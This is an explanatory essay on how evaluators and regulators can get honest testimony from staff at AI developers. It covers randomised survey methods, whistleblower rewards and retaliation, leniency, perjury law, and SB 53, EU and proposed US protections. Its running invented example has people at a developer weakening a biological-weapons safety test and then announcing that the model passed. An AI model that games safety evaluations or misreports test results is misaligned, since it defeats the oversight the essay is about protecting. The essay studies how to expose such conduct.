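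Hard garbling applies the same idea to surveys. Everyone answers a yes-or-no question, and a computer records a fixed share of the answers as "yes" whatever people said. It never changes a "yes" to a "no". If the records leak, anyone recorded as "yes" can say they answered "no" and the computer changed it.

An older method leaves the randomising to respondents, who roll a die in private, say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answer truthfully. But frightened people often say "no" whatever the die shows, and if everyone without a complaint does that, a "yes" can only come from someone who has one. In laboratory experiments, *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) found that hard garbling brought out more information than direct questions. The dice method also did much better than the paper's theory predicted. False accusations left a small but lasting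 bias in the estimates.

### The garment factories

The first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory took place at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) telephoned 2,245 workers from two of its plants outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some workers, chosen at random, were asked directly, while others were first told that the system would record at least one answer in five as "yes".

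| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment almost quadrupled. Two gentler methods had much smaller effects on reporting, and neither effect was significant. In one, interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust. In the other, they didn't ask which team the worker belonged to.

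The workers may have been responding to reassurance rather than to the garbling itself, because the script for that group also said that "it's safe to report an issue". In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) report finding the main effect again in two further surveys, and describe a trial that should help to explain it. They planned to interview 5,377 workers with more closely matched reassurances, setting 20% of answers to "yes" in one group and 1% in another. If workers understand the method and value the protection, the 20% group should report more. The trial also asks about fatal accidents at the factory, which newspapers cover, to find out whether garbling makes people report things that never happened.

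### Sixty people and one question

Suppose an evaluator asks 60 employees of an AI developer, "In the past year, has anyone here made a safety test easier after a model failed it?" The computer sets 20% of the answers to "yes", and the final list has 20 of them. If a share *t* of the employees really said "yes", the recorded share should be *t* + 0.20(1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives

(0.333 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.167,

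so about 17% of them, or ten people, said "yes". The other ten came from the computer, which changed a fifth of the fifty "no" answers. Someone who steals the list and accuses a person recorded as "yes" will be right about half the time.

If the computer changed only 1% of the answers, there would be an average of 0.5 false reports alongside the ten real ones, so a recorded "yes" would be real about 95% of the time. This would give the evaluator better data but leave Ines with hardly any protection.

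The protection at 20% costs a lot of precision in a group this small:

| Who the 60 people are | How the computer chooses which answers to set | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of a much larger workforce | Each answer separately, with a 20% chance | 2% to 32% |
| The whole staff | Each answer separately, with a 20% chance | 5% to 28% |
| The whole staff | Exactly 12 answers, picked in advance | 12% to 21% |

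Boudreau and her colleagues used the method in the last row, setting exactly two answers in every ten to "yes". They note that this protects workers less if the data leak. In a team of five, where exactly one answer is set to "yes", a list showing two "yes" answers proves that somebody complained. Deciding separately whether to set each answer to "yes" avoids this, but in a team of six where one person said "yes", the interval would run from zero to about half of the team. Many of the important secrets at an AI developer are held by teams of about that size.

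Even a precise survey result wouldn't tell the evaluator whether ten "yes" answers were about Paul's test or ten different tests. The survey can justify spending another week on the logs, but somebody still has to tell the evaluator which logs to open. Waiting for several people to complain about the same manager may also be a mistake. In Bangladesh, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that a team with one victim had only an 8% to 17% chance of having a second, depending on the type of harassment.

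### Paying people to come forward

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) identifies who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The frauds remain alleged because the companies settled before any verdict, almost always without admitting wrongdoing.

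In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues think the main reason is money. The US government pays for much of American health care, and under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

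Dyck and colleagues also tested other explanations. Employees in regulated industries generally weren't more likely to expose fraud. Employees in industries with flatter hierarchies were more likely to, but this didn't explain the gap. However, they studied only 27 employee whistleblowers in detail in the whole sample, and health care is unusual in other ways. For example, a nurse who sees a false bill may feel a duty to patients that an accountant at a software company doesn't have.

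The later study *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to an experiment. It used three appeals-court rulings that raised the potential rewards under the False Claims Act in only some parts of the country. Courts in the affected districts then received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the allegations there 36.5% longer, and a slightly larger share of the lawsuits ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mostly attracted worthless claims, that share should have fallen. Whistleblowers were also no less likely than before to complain inside the company first.

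Rewards might also prevent wrongdoing. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimate that the whistleblower provision of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act reduced the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12% to 22%. That provision created the SEC's reward programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million.

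The payments vary a lot from year to year. The SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people in the 2024 financial year (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) and just over $60 million to 48 people in 2025 (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), so the average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million. It then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August 2026 total payments were slightly ahead of the previous year's, but Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found that the average award had never been smaller.

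The SEC refuses an award if the whistleblower sent the information only after the agency, or certain other authorities, had asked about the subject. Rewards can therefore help an investigation begin by encouraging employees to contact the SEC first, but they give a witness who has already received a subpoena no reason to answer honestly or say more.

Rewards may also be too small for people at AI developers. In the earlier example, Ines expected to lose $195,000 by telling the truth. If she thought she had a 5% chance of an award worth 20% of the penalty, the penalty would have to be $19.5 million before the expected award covered her loss. For an employee who expected to lose $2.2 million, the penalty would have to be $220 million. There may also be no penalty, since a company can shorten a safety test without defrauding its investors or the government.

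Some people also dislike being paid to report a colleague. For *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Offering money could backfire when the employees knew that absent colleagues might be punished, which he attributes to a dislike of being paid to harm others. However, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that rewards increased reporting without substantially weakening people's other motives. Laboratory participants don't have to work together afterwards, so Fiorin's result may be the better guide to how Ines would feel about being paid to report Paul.

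### What happens to people who speak

The reward has to make up for whatever the company does to the whistleblower. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the employees who gave their names alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many said they wouldn't blow the whistle again. As Dey and colleagues note, the well-known 82% figure describes only 17 people. Some of them had sued for wrongful dismissal, so it is unclear whether the company dismissed them for speaking out or they spoke out because of the dismissal.

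Dey and colleagues examined a much larger group, using what employees said in their False Claims Act lawsuits about how the company had responded:

| Company's response, according to the whistleblower | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | More than a third |
| Harassment | About 16% |
| Threats | About 10% |
| Demotion | About 6% |
| No retaliation | 21% |

So about four in five alleged some form of retaliation, nearly the same share as in the small sample. They were suing their employers, so they had an interest in describing them as vindictive.

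The long-term damage was smaller than such stories suggest. Up to ten years later, whistleblowers' incomes were about 7% to 9% lower than those of similar colleagues at the same company, a difference of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Their expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years, ignoring interest. But Dey and colleagues estimated incomes from the median for each person's neighbourhood, so they would miss a whistleblower who earned much less but kept the same house. They also looked up 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. Of these, 52% had moved to a job at least as good as the old one, though people whose careers have collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile there.

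Retaliation therefore seems common, and lasting ruin less so. This is some comfort to a person deciding whether to speak, but Ines can't know in advance which group she will be in. An engineer at an AI developer might also lose unvested shares worth far more than $140,000.

### Protecting people who make things up

Anything that makes a true report safer or more profitable can do the same for a false one. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this in a laboratory, where they could see who was telling the truth. One participant played an employer who could break the rules, another played an employee who could report a violation, truthfully or not, and a third played a prosecutor who decided whether to investigate. Employers did better by dismissing unproductive employees, but in one version of the game they could not dismiss anyone who had filed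 a report.

This protection led employees to report more real misconduct. But it also gave unproductive employees a reason to invent some, and prosecutors became less willing to act on reports. As a result, employers broke the rules no less often than they did without protection. In another version, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. They made far fewer unfounded reports, and employers behaved better.

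That rule would be hard to apply outside a laboratory. An honest employee can rarely be sure what an investigation will find, and Ines doesn't know why Paul wanted the questions removed. If her protection depended on proving that he meant to cheat, she might say nothing. US and British laws instead protect people who reasonably believe what they report. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* argues that where retaliation is severe, larger rewards are necessary and must come with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports.

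Field evidence on rewards is more encouraging than the laboratory result on protection. In Dyck and colleagues' data, a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in health care, where rewards are large, than in other industries. But false or useless reports take up time. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. That year the SEC also barred five people from the programme under a rule against repeated frivolous claims for awards.

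### Forgiving a witness's own part

A full account would incriminate Ines as well as Paul, and neither money nor anonymity solves that problem. Many insiders share it, because the people who know most about wrongdoing have often taken part in it. The SEC reduced four awards in 2025 because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. These reductions are understandable, but they mean that some of the best-informed witnesses are paid less.

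Competition authorities have gone furthest in forgiving such people. In a cartel, competing companies agree on prices, usually without anyone outside knowing. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised that the first member to report a cartel will escape criminal charges if it cooperates and meets certain other conditions. If it reports before an investigation begins, its cooperating employees escape charges too. The other members still face fines, and their executives can go to prison.

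The promise works by making cartel members afraid of each other. Suppose two companies would each pay a $10 million fine if convicted, and investigators have a 20% chance of catching them if neither confesses. A company that confesses first pays no fine but loses $3 million in cartel profits. If it trusts its partner completely, silence costs an average of $2 million, so it stays silent. But if it thinks there is a chance *x* that the partner will confess, silence costs an average of 10*x* + 2(1 − *x*) million dollars. That exceeds $3 million once *x* is above one in eight, so a little distrust is enough to make both companies hurry to confess.

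The economist Nathan Miller examined twenty years of US cartel cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). The number of cartels discovered rose soon after the 1993 leniency reform and later fell below its earlier level. Miller concluded that leniency had exposed existing cartels and then discouraged companies from forming new ones. This is the most likely explanation, though fewer discoveries could also mean that the remaining cartels had become better at hiding.

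A race to confess inside a company could let the person who gave an order escape punishment while the person who carried it out takes the blame. Paul, who gave the order, might reach the investigator first and say that Ines had edited the question list. The log would support his claim, because the edit came from her account. The cartel policy partly guards against this by denying leniency to a company that forced others to join or was clearly the leader. A rule for employees would need a similar exception for managers who gave the instructions.

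The Méndez Principles warn that hints of leniency can also produce false evidence. It is safer to publish the terms beforehand and promise the same treatment to anyone who gives a full and accurate account, including someone who says the fifty questions really were faulty.

### The pilots' reports

Aviation has a reporting system for people who have made mistakes and would rather not tell the authority that licenses them. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

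The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details and send back the part of the form with the reporter's name, so NASA has no record of who wrote the report. NASA publishes warnings and a searchable database based on the reports.

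A report also brings limited leniency. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This promise has several exceptions:

- The violation must have been inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It must not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
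- The pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA has received well over a million reports. The reports can't show how common any mistake is, because people choose what to report and some may write mainly to protect their licences. Nor can anyone say how much of the long decline in airline accidents is due to the reporting system, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. But the reports describe many errors that caused no damage and that no inspector would have seen.

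An AI developer could use such a system for mistakes such as a mislabelled dashboard, a test run on the wrong version of a model, or a safeguard that somebody forgot to switch on. It wouldn't help Ines, because she shortened the test on purpose and the aviation rules exclude deliberate violations. That exclusion makes sense for pilots, because the system is meant mainly to discover accidental errors. At an AI developer, some of the most important facts may concern deliberate decisions made under pressure, and the people who know about them would get no protection.

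### Punishing lies

US law has several overlapping offences for people who mislead federal investigators:

| Offence | What the person does | Oath needed? | Usual maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Knowingly tells a federal agency something false that matters to its work | No | 5 years |
| Obstruction of an agency's proceeding | Corruptly tries to influence or impede it | No | 5 years |
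| Destroying or falsifying records | Does so to impede a federal investigation | No | 20 years |
| Perjury | Swears to something important that they don't believe | Yes | 5 years |

A one-word answer can be enough for the first offence. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents visited a union official at home and asked whether he had taken money from a company whose workers the union represented. He falsely answered "no", though the agents already had records proving that he had. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and refused to make an exception for people who simply deny their guilt.

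These laws protect federal investigations, so lying to a private evaluator isn't normally a crime under them. It can become one if the lie is meant to reach the government. In 2004, former executives of the software company Computer Associates pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after lying to the company's law firm, expecting it to pass their statements on to the government.

The threat of prison makes lying less attractive, but telling the truth would still do Ines just as much harm. She can instead decline to answer federal investigators, and the Constitution protects her from being forced to incriminate herself. She can say that she doesn't remember, which prosecutors will struggle to disprove. Or she can give a true answer to a slightly different question.

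The Supreme Court considered an answer of that last kind in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. He had also had a personal account there for nearly five years. The Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, because his answer was literally true and it was the lawyer's job to notice that it didn't address the question. Some palters are therefore not perjury, and a well-advised witness will know this.

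Heavier penalties can also silence honest people. An innocent mistake isn't a crime, but a witness may doubt that a prosecutor will see it as innocent. Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot, was acquitted, but he first had to go through an indictment and a trial. An engineer who is 80% sure the first run was on 3 March could help an investigator by saying so, but if her lawyer has just explained the law on false statements, she may instead say she can't recall the date.

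The penalties make it especially hard to take back a lie. Suppose Ines falsely tells a federal investigator in June that there was only one test run, and regrets it in July. She thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will discover the lie and a 50% chance that prosecutors will then charge her, so keeping quiet carries a 15% risk of being charged. If she thinks correcting herself carries a 20% risk, she will stick to the lie. Under US law, a witness who lies in court or before a grand jury can avoid a perjury charge by admitting it during the same proceeding, if the lie hasn't yet done substantial harm and isn't about to come out anyway. The law on false statements to agencies has no such provision, although prosecutors can decide not to bring a case. An investigator who wants corrections should therefore set a period in advance during which people can make them safely.

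Penalties are still worth having. Without them, Joseph Sullivan would have risked little more than his job by deceiving the Federal Trade Commission about Uber's breach. They may also lead some people who would have lied to refuse to answer instead, which misleads an investigator less. But penalties work best alongside something that makes it less risky to tell the truth, or witnesses may just learn to say less.

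### Learning and accountability

Investigators who forgive people in exchange for information give up some power to punish them. This is usually worthwhile when the mistake was honest. Disciplining an engineer who ran the wrong version of a test doesn't do much good, but if she describes what happened, other teams can avoid the same mistake.

Leniency is harder to justify when the act was deliberate. If the released model helps somebody make a weapon, the victims will want to know why the engineer who ran the worthless test kept her job. Leniency also makes it easier to go along with wrongdoing. On 3 March, Ines might tell herself that she can obey Paul now and report him later without being punished.

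But strict punishment achieves little if it keeps the facts hidden. Suppose ten teams each shorten a test on their manager's orders, and everyone expects punishment. One case comes out, and the company punishes an engineer and a manager. Now suppose engineers who report get leniency but managers don't, and six cases come out. The company forgives six engineers, punishes six managers and retests six models. Forgiving the junior person can therefore lead to more accountability overall, provided it brings out enough cases and doesn't extend to whoever gave the order. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real effect at an AI developer.

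The timing of the report also matters. A report before 12 March could have stopped the developer from releasing the model, so it would be reasonable to promise Ines complete forgiveness until that date. But if the promise then expired altogether, she would have no reason to speak in June. The SEC deals with late reports by reducing the award, as it did eight times in 2025. A developer could likewise give less leniency to people who wait but always leave them something to gain, unless they have already lied to an investigator and missed the deadline for correcting it.

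## What does the law protect when AI company staff talk?

Ines can't count on her employer to forgive her, so before she talks she needs to know what retaliation the law forbids. That depends largely on whom she tells. Most whistleblower laws specify whom a worker may inform and about what, and a worker who says the same thing to somebody else may have no protection.

| Whom Ines tells | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
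|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Yes, if she uses the company's reporting channel | Yes |
| A regulator | Only the state Attorney General or a federal authority | Yes | Yes, and members of Congress |
| A law firm the company hired | Unclear | Yes, if the firm runs the reporting channel; otherwise unclear | Probably |
| An outside evaluator | No | Not as such | No |

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. The 2019 EU directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a bill with sponsors from both parties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have written in support of it. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, records no action since the bill went to a committee in May 2025.

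These laws also differ in whom they cover and what those people must believe to be protected. New York's general labour law protects people who report some dangers even when no law has been broken.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must reasonably believe | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or has broken SB 53 | Court orders, lawyers' fees |
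| New York Labor Law | Employees, former employees, some contractors | A practice breaks the law, or is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and their staff, job applicants | The information is true and concerns a breach of listed EU laws | Temporary court orders, compensation under national law |
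| Proposed US act | Current and former employees and contractors | The company has broken federal law, left advanced AI open to theft, or failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### Telling a manager

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped someone make.

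Ines probably qualifies, because assessing this risk is her job. She doesn't know why Paul removed the fifty questions, but she needs only reasonable cause for her belief. She keeps her protection even if the questions turn out to have been faulty.

Ruth, who maintains the system that runs the tests, may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who the law covers. Employees it leaves out can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53. If Ruth reports a danger that breaks no law, she has much weaker legal protection than Ines.

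SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Suppose the company dismisses Ines a month after her report. A judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the report played a part, but a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for running a worthless test. If Ines had to prove that she would otherwise have kept her job, she would lose. Under SB 53, she only has to show that the report probably contributed. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts don't put a number on that standard, but lawyers often suggest about 75%, so 65% would fall short.

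Retaliation is still hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the whistleblower support group AIWI, proposes that courts presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise.

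Ines might prefer not to give her name. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and to send monthly updates to whoever files a report. To use it, she needs only a good-faith belief. The company must show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. Paul is neither an officer nor a director, so this exception wouldn't stop him from seeing a report about himself. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises SB 53 overall but welcomes its protection for internal reporting and the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace.

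The proposed federal act would give Ines more money if she won. If she earned $400,000 a year and spent a year out of work, double back pay would come to $800,000, plus interest. But she would also have lost $1 million in unvested shares, and Gitau and colleagues call the case law on unvested equity unsettled. They want the bill to mention equity, which for many AI company staff would matter more than the doubling of back pay.

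None of these laws gives Ines immunity for her part in shortening the test. They forbid the company to punish her for reporting it, so the company will say it is punishing her for running the shortened test.

### Telling a regulator

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a concern to the state Attorney General or a federal authority. It doesn't list the European Commission or California's Office of Emergency Services, although the latter receives the companies' own reports of safety incidents and must let the public report them too. California's general law protects people who report lawbreaking to other government agencies, but an employee worried about a danger that breaks no law would be safer writing to the Attorney General.

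Since 2011, a separate federal rule, Rule 21F-17, has barred anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC, about a possible securities violation. The rule also applies to private companies, and it prohibits enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication. In 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the company's allegedly illegal restrictions on what staff could disclose.

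The proposed AI act is weaker on such contracts. It would prevent employees from signing away their rights, so a company couldn't enforce a promise of silence against a protected report. But Gitau and colleagues point out that, unlike the SEC's rule, it wouldn't forbid companies from discouraging reports. An employee frightened by her contract may never consult a lawyer who could tell her that part of it is void.

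The SEC rule covers Ines only if her information concerns a possible securities violation. Shortening a safety test isn't a violation by itself, but it could become one if the company told investors that the model had passed the full test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud, whether to a supervisor or to the authorities. Anthropic's staff therefore gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, but OpenAI's staff still lack it.

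In October 2026 three members of Congress introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The bill would cover current and former workers who disclose wrongdoing, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It might protect a worker who discloses that their company made a false public claim about a safety test.

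An employee in Europe can report to a national authority or directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If the employee suffers harm after reporting, the EU Whistleblower Directive requires the employer to prove that it had other grounds for its actions. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office the same information, but European law would probably do little to stop her American employer from dismissing her.

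### Answering the company's lawyer

Whistleblower laws tend to be written for employees who decide to come forward. An employee who answers a lawyer's questions hasn't decided to report anything, so it's less clear that the law protects her.

In *Crawford v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered whether the law protects an employee who reports sexual harassment only when asked. Vicky Crawford hadn't complained about her manager, but she described several incidents when her employer investigated rumours about him and asked what she had seen. The employer took no action against him and soon dismissed her, accusing her of embezzlement. The lower courts held that she had no protection because she had only answered questions. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this, saying it would be "freakish" to protect an employee who reports discrimination on her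 own initiative but not one who says the same thing when her boss asks.

That ruling interprets a discrimination law, and a court might not apply it to AI safety. SB 53 protects internal reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but a partner in an outside law firm isn't an employee. Ines could argue that the firm was acting for managers who do have authority over her, but only after she had been dismissed. The proposed federal act would help by covering reports to any individual "working for the employer" whom she reasonably believes can investigate.

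Ines can avoid most of the uncertainty by sending the same facts in writing to her manager's manager, or to the Attorney General, before the interview. The company may still ask her to keep the interview confidential, but it can't use that request to stop her from going to the SEC. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 because witnesses in its internal investigations had to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no witness whom the statement had stopped from reporting, but it considered the threat itself a breach of Rule 21F-17.

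### Answering an outside evaluator

Ines has less legal protection when she talks to an outside evaluator than when she talks to any of the other three listeners. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal act lists private evaluators among the people she may inform. The federal act would protect her for assisting an investigation only if it is run by Congress, the Justice Department or another appropriate public agency. The EU directive protects some disclosures to the public, for example when danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act on a report, but a confidential conversation with an evaluator is neither a public disclosure nor a report to an authority.

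What she may say therefore depends on her employment contract and on the evaluator's agreement with the company. Even if that agreement lets staff answer freely and forbids retaliation, she didn't sign it, so she needs to know that she can enforce it herself. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over their handling of sensitive information. The researchers contest this, and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, links it to their contact with outside evaluators.

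Staff at outside evaluation organisations have a similar problem. An evaluator who discovers that a developer has misreported a test result isn't the developer's employee, and Gitau and colleagues argue that the federal bill wouldn't protect her if the developer retaliated. They propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The EU directive already covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, which may include evaluation organisations.

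A legislature could close the gap for Ines by adding evaluators to the list of recipients. It would have to define who counts as an evaluator, or an employee could give secrets to an unqualified friend and claim it was an audit. Requiring evaluators to be licensed would solve that problem. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two House members introduced with colleagues in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed evaluators. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these evaluators could see unredacted materials at any time. The summary lists no protection for employees who talk to them.

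### When the danger is legal

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking openly. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because these laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

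When a law protects only reports of crime, an employee has to guess at the law as well as the facts. In 2024 Ines could have been certain that the company had gutted a biological weapons test without knowing whether that was illegal. If it was legal, she might have had no protection, however dangerous the model was.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, made the same argument with an example similar to hers. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any law. The experts suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of conduct.

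SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger whether or not the conduct is illegal. It also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, which makes part of their safety policy legally binding. If Ines's employer promised to run the full test and didn't, it has probably broken SB 53, and she can report that without showing how dangerous the model is.

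But the company writes the framework. If it promises to give every model the same 200 questions, removing fifty is an obvious breach, but if it promises only "appropriate testing", Ines would have to argue that removing them was inappropriate. A law that enforces companies' promises gives them a reason to promise less, and vague promises leave employees with less to report. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, so it is little help to an employee who thinks a chatbot is harming teenagers.

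The proposed federal act would reach further, because it covers dangers to public safety, public health and national security without requiring 50 casualties. If a danger breaks no federal law, however, the act would protect an employee only if she reports a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that the company could then say it had responded, perhaps by holding a meeting, and that she therefore had nothing to report. The objection is sound, although the bill also protects an employee who is wrong about the response if her belief was reasonable. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, which would leave a test that US courts have applied to federal employees for decades. They would also add protection for reporting breaches of state AI laws.

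Protection under the EU directive depends on a breach of the law, but the definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, an engineer in Paris who reported the shortened test would have a good case. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers goes further. Under the code, one sign of a healthy company is that it does not retaliate against staff who tell the AI Office about serious risks.

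### The companies' case for secrecy

AI developers have good reasons to restrict what their staff disclose. A competitor who learns how a company trained its model can save months of work. A description of a safeguard's weakness helps people get around it. The fifty questions, for example, list the hardest problems in making a biological weapon, with correct answers, and the test exists to keep that information from beginners. An employee who copies the test to her own laptop to prove her point creates a new danger that it will reach them.

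A law that protects reports of danger, and not only of crime, also protects employees who misjudge the danger. An engineer who sees one part of a system may not know about a safeguard in another, so companies can reasonably want to hear her concern first.

*A Right to Warn* accepts much of this. It asks companies to allow criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and seeks a right to go public only where no adequate confidential process exists. SB 53 is even more cautious and does not protect employees who go to the press. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials who pass them on must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. For similar reasons, companies may black out parts of the documents they publish, but they must explain the omissions and keep the full version for five years.

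Secrecy is therefore a strong reason not to publish the questions, but a weak reason not to tell the Attorney General that Paul removed fifty of them. Federal law already distinguishes between publishing a trade secret and reporting it in confidence. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, isn't liable under trade secret law. Like older whistleblower laws, the Act doesn't protect people who report dangers that involve no violation of law.

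### What companies may not say

Laws can also require the company itself to be honest. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their own framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

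The ban also covers statements made to people other than officials. In the invented case, the developer announced that its model had passed the required test. This was literally true of the second run but could still mislead, so the literal truth that might protect a witness from a perjury charge wouldn't protect the company here. A company that told an outside evaluator the same thing could also break the law. It is less clear whether an answer Ines gives in an interview counts as the company's statement or only as hers.

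Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. New York will have a similar ban when its RAISE Act takes effect, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, gives that date as 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the ban in nearly the same terms as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. New York employees will also be able to report breaches of the duties in the Act.

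The European penalties are much larger. The AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The fine applies to negligence as well as deliberate deception, so a company has a reason to find out what its engineers know before it answers.

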